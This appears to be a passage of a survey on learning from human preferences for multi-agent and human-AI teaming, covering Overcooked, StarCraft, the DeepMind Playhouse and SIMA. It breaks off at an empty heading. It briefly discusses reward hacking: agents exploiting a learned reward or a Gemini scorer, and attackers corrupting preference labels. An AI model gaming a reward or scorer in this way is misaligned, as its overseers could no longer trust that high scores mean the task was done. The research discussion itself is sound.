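In their 2024 work on preference-based learning, Zhang and colleagues built a pipeline for agents that learn from a fixed set of compared games and cannot try anything out during training. Each pair of games has one label per agent. The pipeline has four steps:

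1. A neural network predicts a reward for each agent at every step. The program adjusts the network until its totals make the recorded labels probable under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. While fitting these rewards, the program also penalises sudden changes between neighbouring steps.
3. A second network learns by imitation how likely each action is in the dataset.
4. The agents train on the predicted rewards, minus a penalty for actions that are rare in the dataset.

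The smoothing in step 2 addresses the problem of assigning credit over time. Suppose the labels imply that a 400-step game deserves a total reward of 2. The network could put all of it on the last step or give 0.005 to every step, and both would fit the labels equally well. The agents learn more easily from the even spread because they get feedback at every step. The smoothing penalty is the sum of squared changes in reward from one step to the next, so it is 4 when all the reward is on the last step and zero when the reward is spread evenly.

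In step 4, the reward for a joint action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sum_i \tilde r_i(s,a_i) + \beta \log \pi_b(a \mid s),$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is agent $i$'s predicted reward, rescaled to a standard range, and $\pi_b$ is the imitation network. With $\beta = 1$, a joint action that the network gives a probability of one half loses 0.7 points, and one with a probability of 1 per cent loses 4.6. Without such a penalty, the agents may pursue an unfamiliar action that the reward network happens to overrate, and they never get to find out that it fails.

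### Which games the dataset must contain

A dataset that covers the best policy is enough to learn a good policy for a single agent, but Zhang and colleagues use two one-step games to prove that covering an equilibrium is not enough when there are several agents. The tables show the row player's reward, which the column player wants to keep low.

| Game 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 1 |
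| Down | 0 | 0.5 |

| Game 2 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 0 |
| Down | 1 | 0.5 |

The only equilibrium is (Up, Left) in game 1 and (Down, Right) in game 2. Suppose the dataset contains only these two outcomes. Both are worth 0.5 in both games, so the judge is equally likely to prefer either one, and the learner cannot tell which game it is in. Whatever policy it chooses, its Nash gaps in the two games add up to 1, so the gap is at least 0.5 in one of them. Comparing (Up, Left) with (Down, Left) would distinguish the games, because the row player prefers the first outcome in game 1 and the second in game 2.

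A dataset has unilateral coverage if it contains an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is enough to find an approximate equilibrium. For each joint policy, their algorithm calculates the largest Nash gap consistent with the data, then picks the policy for which this is smallest. Policies that the data cover poorly could have large gaps, so the algorithm avoids them. The covered equilibrium has a small worst-case gap because the data include both it and every single-agent deviation from it. The chosen policy's worst-case gap is no larger, so its true gap is also small.

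Unilateral coverage requires much less than full coverage. In a one-step game where four agents have five actions each, a deterministic equilibrium and its single-agent deviations make up 17 of the 625 joint actions. However, searching through every joint policy is impractical, so the experiments use the four-step pipeline instead.

### What different datasets taught the agents

Zhang and colleagues tested the pipeline with simulated labels. They trained expert agents by ordinary reinforcement learning and kept partly trained versions as rookies. A program then compared recorded games by sampling preferences from a Bradley-Terry model of their true returns. The Overcooked dataset had 960 games, and each dataset for the other tasks had 38,400. In the Spread task, agents have to cover landmarks without colliding. In Reference, two agents each know only the other's target and have to communicate.

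| Games in the dataset | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of experts, experts with one rookie, all rookies, and random play | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| Half experts, a quarter experts with one rookie, a quarter random | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Three-quarters experts, a quarter random | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Experts only | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

In Overcooked, agents that learned only from expert games scored almost nothing. A simpler explanation than the theorem is that comparing games of about equal quality reveals little about what makes a game good. Scores rose from 35.3 with a dataset of expert and random play to 221.8 with one that also included games in which one agent departs from expert play. This is better evidence for unilateral coverage, but the extra games also add play of middling quality, and the experiment measured scores rather than Nash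 gaps.

Variety made no difference in Spread, and in Tag, where agents chase a faster opponent, it mattered less than the share of expert games.

The penalty on unfamiliar actions was essential in Overcooked, where the score was zero without it and 239 at the usual setting. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents that learned only from experts had the same penalty. Smoothing raised the score from −22.2 to −20.8 in Spread and from −21.9 to −18.9 in Reference, but scores in Tag and Overcooked were slightly higher without it.

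Agents could perform well even when the learned rewards did not match the true ones step by step. In Overcooked, the error in the predicted rewards was about as large as if the predictions had been unrelated to the true rewards, yet the agents scored almost as much as in the best version of the experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward for cooking a soup and a reward for serving it arrive at different times but lead to similar totals, because each soup must be both cooked and served.

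The method did worse relative to random play with larger teams. In Spread with four agents, it scored −31.1 per agent, compared with −50.8 for random play. With seven agents, it scored −25.5, which was worse than random play's −23.6.

### Learning without a separate reward model

Fitting a reward first and training a policy afterwards gives errors two chances to build up. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, combine the two stages for teams that share one reward. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking joint action $a$ in state $s$ and playing well from then on, and $V(s')$ the value of the next state. The reward for the action is the difference between the two:

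$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Any estimate of $Q$ and $V$ therefore determines a reward, which in turn determines the probability of each possible answer to a comparison. O-MAPL adjusts $Q$ and $V$ directly until the recorded answers become probable.

To make this manageable for a team, it builds the team's value from one value per agent:

$$Q(s,a) = b + \sum_i w_i\, q_i(o_i,a_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

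where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ can observe. The weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ can change with the situation. Bui and colleagues prove that this weighted sum keeps the fitting problem well behaved, whereas a more flexible two-layer network does not.

The agents then learn by weighted behavioural cloning, in which each recorded action counts in proportion to $\exp((Q-V)/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, a joint action whose $Q$ is 2 above $V$ gets a weight of 7.4, and one whose $Q$ is 2 below gets 0.14. All the agents' actions at a given moment get the same weight, so if one cook did something excellent while the other blundered, both actions count heavily. The method can tell the good action from the bad one only by averaging over many moments in which each was paired with other actions.

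Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on battles from the video game StarCraft II, with 2,000 compared pairs of recordings per task. They found no datasets of human comparisons for teams of agents, so they labelled the pairs in two ways. In one, they marked the recording from the more skilled set of players as preferred. In the other, they used the language model GPT-4o to pick a recording based on details such as each unit's health and position. The table shows the percentage of battles won. "Equal weights" is a version of O-MAPL that adds up the agents' values.

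| Task | Cloning, rule labels | Reward first, then policy, rule labels | Equal weights, rule labels | O-MAPL, rule labels | O-MAPL, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 59.6 | 63.5 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 79.5 |
| corridor | 89.3 | 49.0 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 47.9 | 53.7 | 61.1 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.1 |

With the rule's labels, O-MAPL had the highest win rate outright in 16 of 19 tasks. Corridor was one of the exceptions, and cloning the preferred recordings already won 89.3 per cent of battles there. The version with equal weights usually won almost as often as O-MAPL, so most of the advantage over fitting a reward first came from combining the stages. The standard deviation of the win rates was often more than 20 points, so the consistent pattern across tasks is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

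O-MAPL did better with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's in 18 of the 19 tasks. One likely reason is that the rule ignores what happens in a recording. If a weak team has a good battle and a strong team has a bad one, the rule still prefers the strong team, while a language model can recognise which battle went better. Language models are therefore a promising source of cheap labels, at least where a written description captures what matters. The results don't show that the models' choices match people's, because no one labelled the same battles by hand.

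### A teacher for each agent

The more the agents' jobs differ, the harder it is to judge the team as a whole. Mu, Luan and colleagues (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, 2026) instead give each agent its own teacher, who compares recordings only by how well that agent did its part. Their method, MAGPIE, fits one reward model per agent, adds up the predicted rewards and trains the team on the sum. As the agents improve, it collects new labels in rounds of 300 pairs per agent.

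Mu and colleagues prove that this leads to a Nash equilibrium if, among other conditions, a teacher prefers a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the team's expected return. This condition assumes that much of the credit problem is solved, because a teacher who meets it already knows how one agent's behaviour affects everyone else. The equilibrium may also be poor, as when the two cooks in Forced Coordination stand still.

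The proof also covers imperfect reward models. If each agent's predicted reward is within $\epsilon_r$ of the right value at every step, then no agent can gain more than

$$\frac{2n\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by deviating alone. With three agents, an error of 0.01 and the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the limit is 6 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the limit takes four times as many.

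Without a correction, adding up the rewards also gives an agent more influence on the team's reward if its teacher chooses more consistently, because more consistent choices produce larger reward differences. A teacher who picks the better recording 88 per cent of the time produces a difference of 2, while one who does so 73 per cent of the time produces a difference of 1. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming the same scale for every agent.

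Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on Spread, Reference, the speaker-and-listener task and a simulated phone factory. In the factory, three agents set the speed of successive stages, balancing output against energy use and overflowing queues. MAGPIE did about as well as QMIX, a standard method trained on the true reward, although in Spread it learned slightly more slowly and its final performance was a little lower. It also performed similarly to QMIX in versions of Spread with three to six agents. The learned rewards added little to the computing time.

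The labels came from hand-written rules, one for each role. In Spread, for example, the rule scored an agent on its distance from the landmarks and on collisions, then selected the recording with the higher score. Someone who can write such a score already has a reward that could train the agent directly, so the experiment doesn't cover the case where people most need comparisons.

MAGPIE also beat two methods that use one label for the whole team, but the test favoured MAGPIE. Whenever the agents' labels conflicted, the researchers gave the other methods a random label to imitate an overwhelmed judge, though real judges might often be able to tell which game was better overall.

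### When some of the labels are wrong

A few bad labels can matter more in a group than for a single agent, because an error about one agent's reward changes how the others should respond to that agent. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can alter a fraction $\epsilon$ of the comparisons, including the recordings being compared. The theory assumes that the remaining labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for each agent's true reward, so it too describes simulated judges.

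Their algorithms first fit each agent's reward with a method that limits the influence of suspicious answers. They then estimate the Nash gap cautiously and choose the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. How well this works depends on coverage. For $n$ agents and $m$ comparisons, the bounds are roughly as follows, leaving out factors such as the length of the game.

| What the honest data cover | Limit on the Nash gap | Effect of cutting corruption from 4% to 1% |
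|---|---|---|
| Every relevant direction | $n\epsilon + n/\sqrt{m}$ | First term falls to about a quarter |
| An equilibrium and single-agent deviations | $n\sqrt{\epsilon} + n/\sqrt{m}$ | First term falls by half |

Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the second term. If the attacker keeps corrupting the same share of a growing dataset, the damage in the first term remains. Unilateral coverage, which suffices when the labels are uncorrupted, therefore gives weaker protection against an attacker than full coverage does.

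Both algorithms take too long to run on large games. Nika and colleagues give a faster one that looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this weaker kind of equilibrium, a mediator recommends actions, and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. The limit again grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and the running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

These guarantees suit sabotage or a few careless judges better than ordinary human bias. If most judges overlook a cook who quietly washes dishes, almost every comparison involving that cook is affected. Assuming that only a small fraction of comparisons is corrupted would then make the results seem more reliable than they are. Honest judges may also disagree, which needs to be handled differently.

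### A judge who is also a teammate

The judge does not take part in the game in any of these studies. In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) considered a person who both judges and takes part. This is a kind of assistance game in which the agent learns about the shared reward by asking the person to compare recordings of the two of them working together.

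How hard this is depends on the person's flexibility, meaning how many different strategies they are willing to follow, and on access to their behaviour. Training may take millions of steps, and few people would act in all of them. The agent therefore has to simulate the person's behaviour in the rest, and in these experiments it simulated random moves. In the easiest case, called Specified Orchestration, the person follows one fixed strategy and acts throughout training.

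Bhambri and colleagues adapted three single-agent methods and tested them in simulations, where programs played the part of a person and supplied the comparisons. In some tasks, the agent overtook the person's car on a motorway and merged in front of it. In others, the agent and the person each controlled some of the joints of one walking or swimming robot.

The methods did best under Specified Orchestration. Performance fell when the simulated person switched between three strategies from one episode to the next, especially in a running task where neither side could succeed alone. It fell sharply when the agent had no access to the person's actions, or when that access ended partway through training. A partner that moves at random makes both the practice and the comparisons less useful, since the judge has to assess teamwork with a partner that doesn't act like any particular person. Bhambri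 and colleagues suggest using a clone of the person instead, like those that Carroll and colleagues trained in Overcooked.

A revised version of the work from 2024 adds a study in which 20 people made soup with a helper agent. In one condition they could choose their own strategy and adapt to the helper, and in the other they followed a fixed plan. When free to choose, only six adapted by taking the bowl that the helper passed them, and two of those six finished the task. All ten who fetched their own bowl finished. With the fixed plan, everyone finished, in an average of 46 seconds instead of 93, and they reported less frustration. Part of the difference may be because the fixed plan meant they didn't have to choose a strategy. The study shows that adapting to an agent can be demanding, but it doesn't test whether people can teach an agent while they play, because the participants made no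 judgements.

Bhambri and colleagues described their work as the first on preference-based learning with more than one agent. Later work on data coverage, O-MAPL, agent-specific teachers and corrupted labels has made the learning methods much stronger, but the judges in this work do not take part in the game. People who have to play and judge at the same time have received less attention.

### What simulated labels leave untested

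None of these studies trained agents on comparisons made by people. M3HF used people's written comments rather than comparisons. Simulated labels are easy to produce and let researchers check the result against a known reward. But in some tests they make the learner's assumptions true by design, since Zhang and colleagues generated labels with the same Bradley-Terry model they used to interpret them.

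Their simulated judge was also very reliable, picking the better of two games more than 99 per cent of the time when the games differed by one standard deviation in return. The people in Kompatscher and colleagues' study watched only a single simulated robot, but their preferences were wrong 11 to 13 per cent of the time.

People may also judge clips by regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible from the same starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) draws on a 2022 study which found that regret predicts human choices better than the total reward in a clip does. Suppose one clip shows a cook who dawdles with a finished soup and then serves it, and another shows a cook walking briskly to a distant pot. The first cook earns 20 points and the second none, but a person may well prefer the second clip.

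When two complete games start from the same position, both standards rank them the same way, because the best possible score is the same for each game. Zhang and colleagues compared complete games, so their labels are less open to this objection, though complete games make it harder to tell which step led to the reward. MAGPIE's rules added up scores over clips of 3 to 20 steps, for which the two standards can easily give different rankings.

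Regret is harder to define for a team, because how far a cook fell short depends on whether the judge imagines the same clumsy partner or a better one. If the partner stays the same, a cook who waits patiently behind them may have done nothing wrong, but if the judge imagines a better partner, the same clip shows a lot of lost time. People may switch between these standards without noticing, while a simulated judge that adds up rewards doesn't depend on either standard.

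The amount of labelling is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues used ten comparisons per recorded game, or 9,600 for Overcooked and 384,000 for each of the other tasks. At one minute per comparison, the Overcooked labels would take a person 160 hours. At ten seconds per comparison, each of the larger sets would take more than 1,000 hours. A small group of people could label O-MAPL's 2,000 comparisons per task, so repeating its StarCraft experiments with human judges would be a practical first test.

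## What do demonstrations and human judgement achieve together?

Human judgements are expensive, so most studies of group behaviour simulate them. Between 2020 and 2022, a team at DeepMind collected millions of real ones to train agents that share a simulated house with a person. One player, the setter, looks around and makes a request, such as "take the white robot and place it on the bed", and the other, the solver, carries it out. The team wanted an agent that could act as solver for any person.

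### Why the team started with copying

The programme began with *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues. People can tell whether an agent has met a request, but an untrained agent learns little from their judgements because it almost always fails. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a judge has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success, and all the failures get the same verdict. The team therefore trained agents to imitate people first and left training on judgements for later.

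Pairs of people played 610,608 episodes of up to two minutes in a randomly furnished environment called the Playroom. One player, the setter, saw a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects" and turned it into a specific instruction. This produced 320,144 different instructions.

The agent learned from these recordings by behavioural cloning. It also practised while a discriminator rewarded behaviour that looked human, as in the adversarial imitation of Song and colleagues. In half of the practice episodes, a copy of the agent played the setter. In the other half, the program rebuilt a room from the recordings and replayed the human setter's words and actions, which the team called setter replay. Judges then watched recordings and decided whether each solver had succeeded.

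| Training | Solver's success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20% |
| With extra training to link words and images | 37% |
| With practice and adversarial rewards as well | 47% |
| With setter replay as well | 57% |

The full agent also succeeded 59 per cent of the time with live human setters, compared with more than 90 per cent for human solvers. The agents that had practised completed more tasks than the clones but were worse at predicting what people did in unseen recordings, so accuracy at copying was a poor guide to usefulness.

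The team also trained a network to predict the judges' verdicts, using only episodes between people. Its accuracy was 82 per cent on new human episodes but only 62 per cent on the best agent's. These figures average its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The drop is a good reason to collect judgements of the agent itself.

### A better clone

In 2021 the team moved to the Playhouse, which has several rooms, and recorded about 310,000 five-minute episodes there, nearly three years of play. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes the resulting agent, MIA. The team dropped the practice and the adversarial rewards, and trained MIA by cloning and by having it tell whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode.

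This simpler agent succeeded in over 70 per cent of live interactions with people who were not trying to make it fail, which was 75 per cent of the human success rate. After training on about an hour of further recorded demonstrations, it also learned to clear a table or shelf when asked, a command missing from the original data.

Six scripted tests checked skills such as counting objects and naming colours, and showed how hard it is to write a reward for even a simple request. Someone might reasonably call an object "blue", "light blue" or "cyan", but a script accepts only the answers its programmer thought of. When the team corrected the counting script, scores changed by up to 30 per cent. An agent trained on such a script would learn the programmer's oversights as well as the task.

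### Five million marks

The third paper, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), added human judgements. People first played as setters with the clone as solver. In some sessions a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint, took over its controls when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back. As in DAgger, these corrections show what a person would do in situations caused by the agent's own mistakes. However, the team used them to train the reward model and to find difficult test cases rather than adding them to the cloning data.

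Annotators then went through the recordings and marked moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the request was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, progress included picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. Picking up something else or wandering into another room counted as an error. Annotators also marked what the solver said, giving a positive mark to relevant questions such as "The white or the red one?"

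The annotators made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one annotator. The recordings included sessions with human pairs, which mostly showed long stretches of good behaviour, and the sessions with takeovers, which showed mistakes followed by corrections.

### Comparing moments within one episode

Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two clips was better. In the Playhouse, two episodes usually have different rooms, requests and conversations, so it is hard to compare the solvers fairly. Starting both episodes in the same house with the same request would help at first, but long interactions soon diverge.

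The team therefore compared an episode with itself. If an annotator marks progress between two moments, the later moment counts as better than the earlier one. If the annotator marks an error, the earlier moment counts as better. A network estimates a utility $U_t$ from everything the solver has seen and heard up to time $t$. For two moments $t_1 < t_2$, training minimises

$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1}) & \text{if all the marks in between are positive,} \\ -\ln \sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2}) & \text{if all the marks in between are negative,} \\ C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2 & \text{if there are no marks in between,} \end{cases}$$

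where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The program skips pairs with both kinds of mark in between. The first two lines are the Bradley-Terry model applied to two moments instead of two trajectories, and the team called the method inter-temporal Bradley-Terry. Suppose the annotator marked progress. If the network's utility rises by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it falls by 2, the loss is 2.13. The third line, with a weight $C$, keeps utility steady when nothing noteworthy happens.

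The reward model started as a copy of the cloned agent, so it began with some of what that agent had learned about the objects and the language. To create extra examples of errors, in a third of cases the program replaced the setter's instruction or the solver's words with those from another episode, which almost always made the solver's behaviour wrong.

### Practising with recorded people

The agent then practised by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step was the change in utility,

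$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t,$$

so the rewards over an episode add up to the final utility minus the initial one. This discourages an obvious way of cheating. If picking up the duck raises the utility by 1 and dropping it lowers the utility by 1, an agent that repeatedly picks it up and drops it gains nothing. A reward for every pick-up would have encouraged exactly that.

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people could take part in, so the team used setter replay again and let the agent act differently from the original solver. During this practice, the agent also kept cloning the recordings of human pairs, which helped keep its behaviour human-like.

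### How well it worked with people

In live five-minute sessions, human setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The agent trained on both demonstrations and judgements succeeded 89 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of the success rate of people in the same role. It succeeded significantly more often than an agent trained by cloning alone, and finished sooner. In a scripted test of putting one object next to another, further cloning no longer helped, but training on the reward model roughly doubled the success rate. The agent trained on both also outperformed a clone with more than twice as many parameters. The gains were larger for physical tasks than for answering questions.

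This improvement evidently depended on a reward that reflected what people meant, and not only on practice, which a clone doesn't get. The team also trained an agent by cloning and practice with rewards from the six scripted tests. It did well on those tests but poorly on 162 difficult scenarios taken from human play, where people judged the results. How the team used the marks mattered too. A reward model trained to predict the marks themselves, instead of comparing moments, also led to a better agent than cloning did, but a significantly worse one than the inter-temporal model did.

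The team then tested whether repeating the process would help with requests to build a tower. They collected and annotated 55,000 episodes with the clone, trained a reward model and used it to train a new agent. People then played another 66,000 episodes with that agent, annotators marked them, and the team updated the reward model and trained a second agent. Each round improved performance, and the second agent scored higher than people did on this task. Two rounds on one task can't show how long such gains would continue, and the 121,000 episodes took a lot of human time.

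### What the 2022 method could not do

A replayed setter cannot react to the agent. If the agent asks which ball to put in the box, it gets no answer, so it cannot learn from a real exchange. Abramson and colleagues tried replacing the recording with a clone of the human setters. The resulting solvers did as well as those trained with recordings in live sessions and on easier scenarios, but worse on difficult ones. Cloned setters have to produce requests that are sensible, possible and varied, which is hard in itself.

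The judgements also favour the short term. Annotators find it easiest to judge what has just happened, and every mark counts equally. If a toy robot is blocking the way to the orange duck, the agent needs to move it, but the annotators' instructions list picking up the wrong object as an error, so the agent could learn to avoid this step. The discount factor of 0.96 used in reinforcement learning adds to the problem, because a reward 50 steps away counts for only 13 per cent of its value.

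The third limit is that the reward model is useful only for behaviour close to what the annotators have seen. As the agent improves, it starts doing things they never marked, so they have to annotate again. This is why the tower-building agent needed a second round of annotation.

### SIMA and a team game

DeepMind's next project, SIMA, extended the work to a wider range of environments. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) collected data from more than ten 3D environments, including the Playhouse and commercial games such as *No Man's Sky*. The agent saw the screen and used a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The team trained it by cloning, without preference training, and mainly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. People judged the agent only in testing, when typically five experts on a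 game rated each video.

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) combined imitation and preferences in *Bleeding Edge*, a game for two teams of four. The researchers trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, then gave it a small task from the start of a match. Players leave their launch island by one of three jump pads, and the researchers wanted the agent always to choose a particular one.

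1. The original clone reached a pad in 56 per cent of attempts, but not always the same one.
2. Further cloning on 300 good recordings, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89 per cent.
3. A program ranked the agent's attempts, placing the chosen pad first, other pads second and failures last, with quicker attempts ahead within each group. These rankings trained a reward model.
4. The agent cloned the fifth of its attempts that the reward model scored highest, then practised for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play.

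By the end, the agent reached the chosen pad almost every time. The reward model was over 90 per cent accurate after only about 100 comparisons, which ranking 15 attempts can supply. This low number depended on reusing what the agent had already learned from human play. However, a rule generated the preferences, so they contained no human error, and the agent only had to find its way to a pad, not cooperate with teammates.

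The experiment also shows that even an agent trained on good demonstrations needs varied behaviour when people, or rules, judge it. Without the extra cloning in step 4, training towards the right-hand pad reached only about 40 per cent success in a day. Half the episodes began on the right of the island, but only 1 per cent of the agent's successful trips to that pad started there, so it rarely had a success to learn from. A reward model that did not reuse the agent's network fell to about 20 per cent accuracy for this pad. Jelley and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to reward short trips from one starting point, where most of the successes began, instead of trips to the right-hand pad.

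### A language model as setter and judge

*SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, uses a version of Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, as the agent. The team trained it first on recorded human play, supplemented with some reasoning and dialogue written by Gemini, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA agent and came close to human performance in the games it had trained on. Two Gemini models without training on game actions succeeded only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of the time, so demonstrations were still essential. In *Minecraft*, which was not in its training data, SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 kinds of task, while its predecessor completed two.

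The team then had the agent teach itself in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that was also new to it. One Gemini model watched the game and set tasks, the agent attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each video from 0 to 100. The agent trained on the scored attempts and tried again. People played only a small part in the scoring. The team adjusted the scoring model's written instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of trajectories.

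On a fixed set of tasks, the agent passed fewer than a quarter at first and all of them by the end. Its average score eventually exceeded that of experienced human players. The model that had supplied the rewards also gave these scores, so the agent may partly have learned what that model scores highly. A separate test, in which people directed the agents through the game's stages of development, is more convincing. The self-taught agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

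The scoring model draws on general knowledge of language and video, so it can judge a game that no annotator has marked. This largely removes the most expensive limit in Playhouse, the need for new human marks whenever the agent's behaviour changes. It still needs occasional checks against human judgement, because an agent that keeps training on its scores will also learn behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly.

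The short-term bias is weaker but remains. The scoring model evaluates a whole attempt, so it can reward a detour that helps later. People can also compare whole attempts more easily than in the Playhouse, because each attempt starts from a saved game with one fixed instruction. But *SIMA 2* reports that the agent still struggles with long, multi-step tasks. The agent also has a short memory because it must respond quickly.

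Unlike the replayed setter it replaces, the Gemini task setter changes its requests as the agent plays, but it reacts only with instructions. The first SIMA study covered only single-player interactions, and in the two-person recordings for SIMA 2, the setter could affect the game only by telling the solver what to do. The setter had a body in the Playhouse, but most requests still left the work to the solver. An agent trained this way can learn to fetch an onion when asked, but has had little practice with a cook who reaches for the same onion without saying anything.

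## Does an agent need human data to cooperate with people?

People cannot take part in all of an agent's practice, so it needs substitute partners during training. These could be a human proxy, which is a model trained on recordings of people to act like them, or a group of artificial agents that learned without human data.

### Private conventions

Carroll and colleagues compared both options in 2019. They trained one agent by self-play and another in a population of three agents that practised together. A third agent practised with a human proxy:

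1. The researchers split the recorded human games for each kitchen into two halves and cloned a player from each half.
2. In four of the five kitchens, the agent first practised with copies of itself. Agents that began with a competent clone tended to let it do all the work.
3. The program gradually replaced the copies with the first clone, which stayed fixed while the agent learned.
4. The second clone, which the agent had never met, served as a test partner.

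If $V(\pi,\rho)$ is a team's expected score when the agent follows policy $\pi$ and its partner follows $\rho$, self-play maximizes $V(\pi,\pi)$, while training with a proxy maximizes $V(\pi,\rho_{\text{clone}})$. The recordings used to train the two clones total about 48 minutes of play per kitchen, assuming 400 steps a minute, the speed at which people later played with the agents.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). However, the researchers had excluded 41 games, largely because people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over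 self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents developed habits that only their own copies shared. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only the top pot, so they waited for the human to empty it while the human filled the other one. In Coordination Ring they relied on a particular direction of travel for each part of the job and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the clone used both pots. It kept to its own route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to follow the human's choice when carrying onions.

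The clone may also have helped because it acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so its partner experiences more situations. This might help even if the clone did not resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens. Gessler and colleagues later found that most of the performance lost when separately trained agents were paired in Counter Circuit came from unfamiliar situations, which makes the explanation more plausible.

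### Varying the partners

If variety is what matters, artificial partners can supply it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, developed a method called Fictitious Co-Play to do this:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: untrained, about half as good as it eventually became, and fully trained. This gives a pool of 96 partners.
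3. Freeze the partners, so that they cannot adapt to the new agent.
4. Train the new agent by reinforcement learning, drawing a partner at random from the pool for each game.

The new agent therefore maximises its average score across the pool:

$$\max_\pi \; \frac{1}{96}\sum_{j=1}^{96} V(\pi,\rho_j).$$

Agents that train separately may settle on different conventions, and their earlier versions provide weaker partners. Training with these weaker partners evidently helped more than training with a larger number of experts. In tests with a human proxy, teams averaged 10.6 deliveries with the full method, 4.7 when the pool contained only the 32 fully trained agents, and 8.4 when it contained three versions of each of just four agents.

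In the trial with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population, or with a human clone (p < 0.001 for each comparison). However, the clone had learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen, compared with half of about 16 in the 2019 study. The trial shows that an agent trained without human data can work well with people, but it was a weak test of what human data can do.

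Later methods deliberately make the artificial partners differ. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) rewards a population for behaving unpredictably as a whole. CoMeDi looks for agents that score badly with one another, a sign that their conventions differ, and guards against agents that sabotage the game. In Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), each partner has a hidden preference, such as a dislike of picking up dishes.

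### Varying the kitchen

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, returned to self-play but changed the kitchen for every game. "Zero-shot" means that the agent has not practised with its new partner. Training repeats this loop for three billion steps:

1. A program takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens and places onions, dishes, pots and serving counters where the cooks can reach them.
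2. It adds further equipment, picks starting positions and sometimes rotates the kitchen. If the equipment is laid out as in one of the five original kitchens, it starts again, which keeps those kitchens for testing.
3. One policy controls both cooks for a game.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, and the program makes a new kitchen.

The agent maximises the average of $V_m(\pi,\pi)$, its expected score in kitchen $m$, over as many as $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ possible kitchens. A habit such as always using the top pot is of little use when the pots are somewhere else in the next kitchen. The agent is more likely to keep habits that work in almost any kitchen, such as stepping out of a partner's way. It also needs a memory of the current game, and versions without one failed to learn.

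Eighty people tested the agent, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. The agent had not trained in these kitchens, but it scored significantly higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had. E3T, which had also trained in these kitchens, scored highest. It is a self-play method that makes one partner act partly at random and learns to predict what the partner will do.

In simulation, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T both scored zero in 100 new kitchens. Their skill with new partners depended on having trained in the same kitchen. Recordings of people in one kitchen may likewise be of little help in another.

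### Varying both

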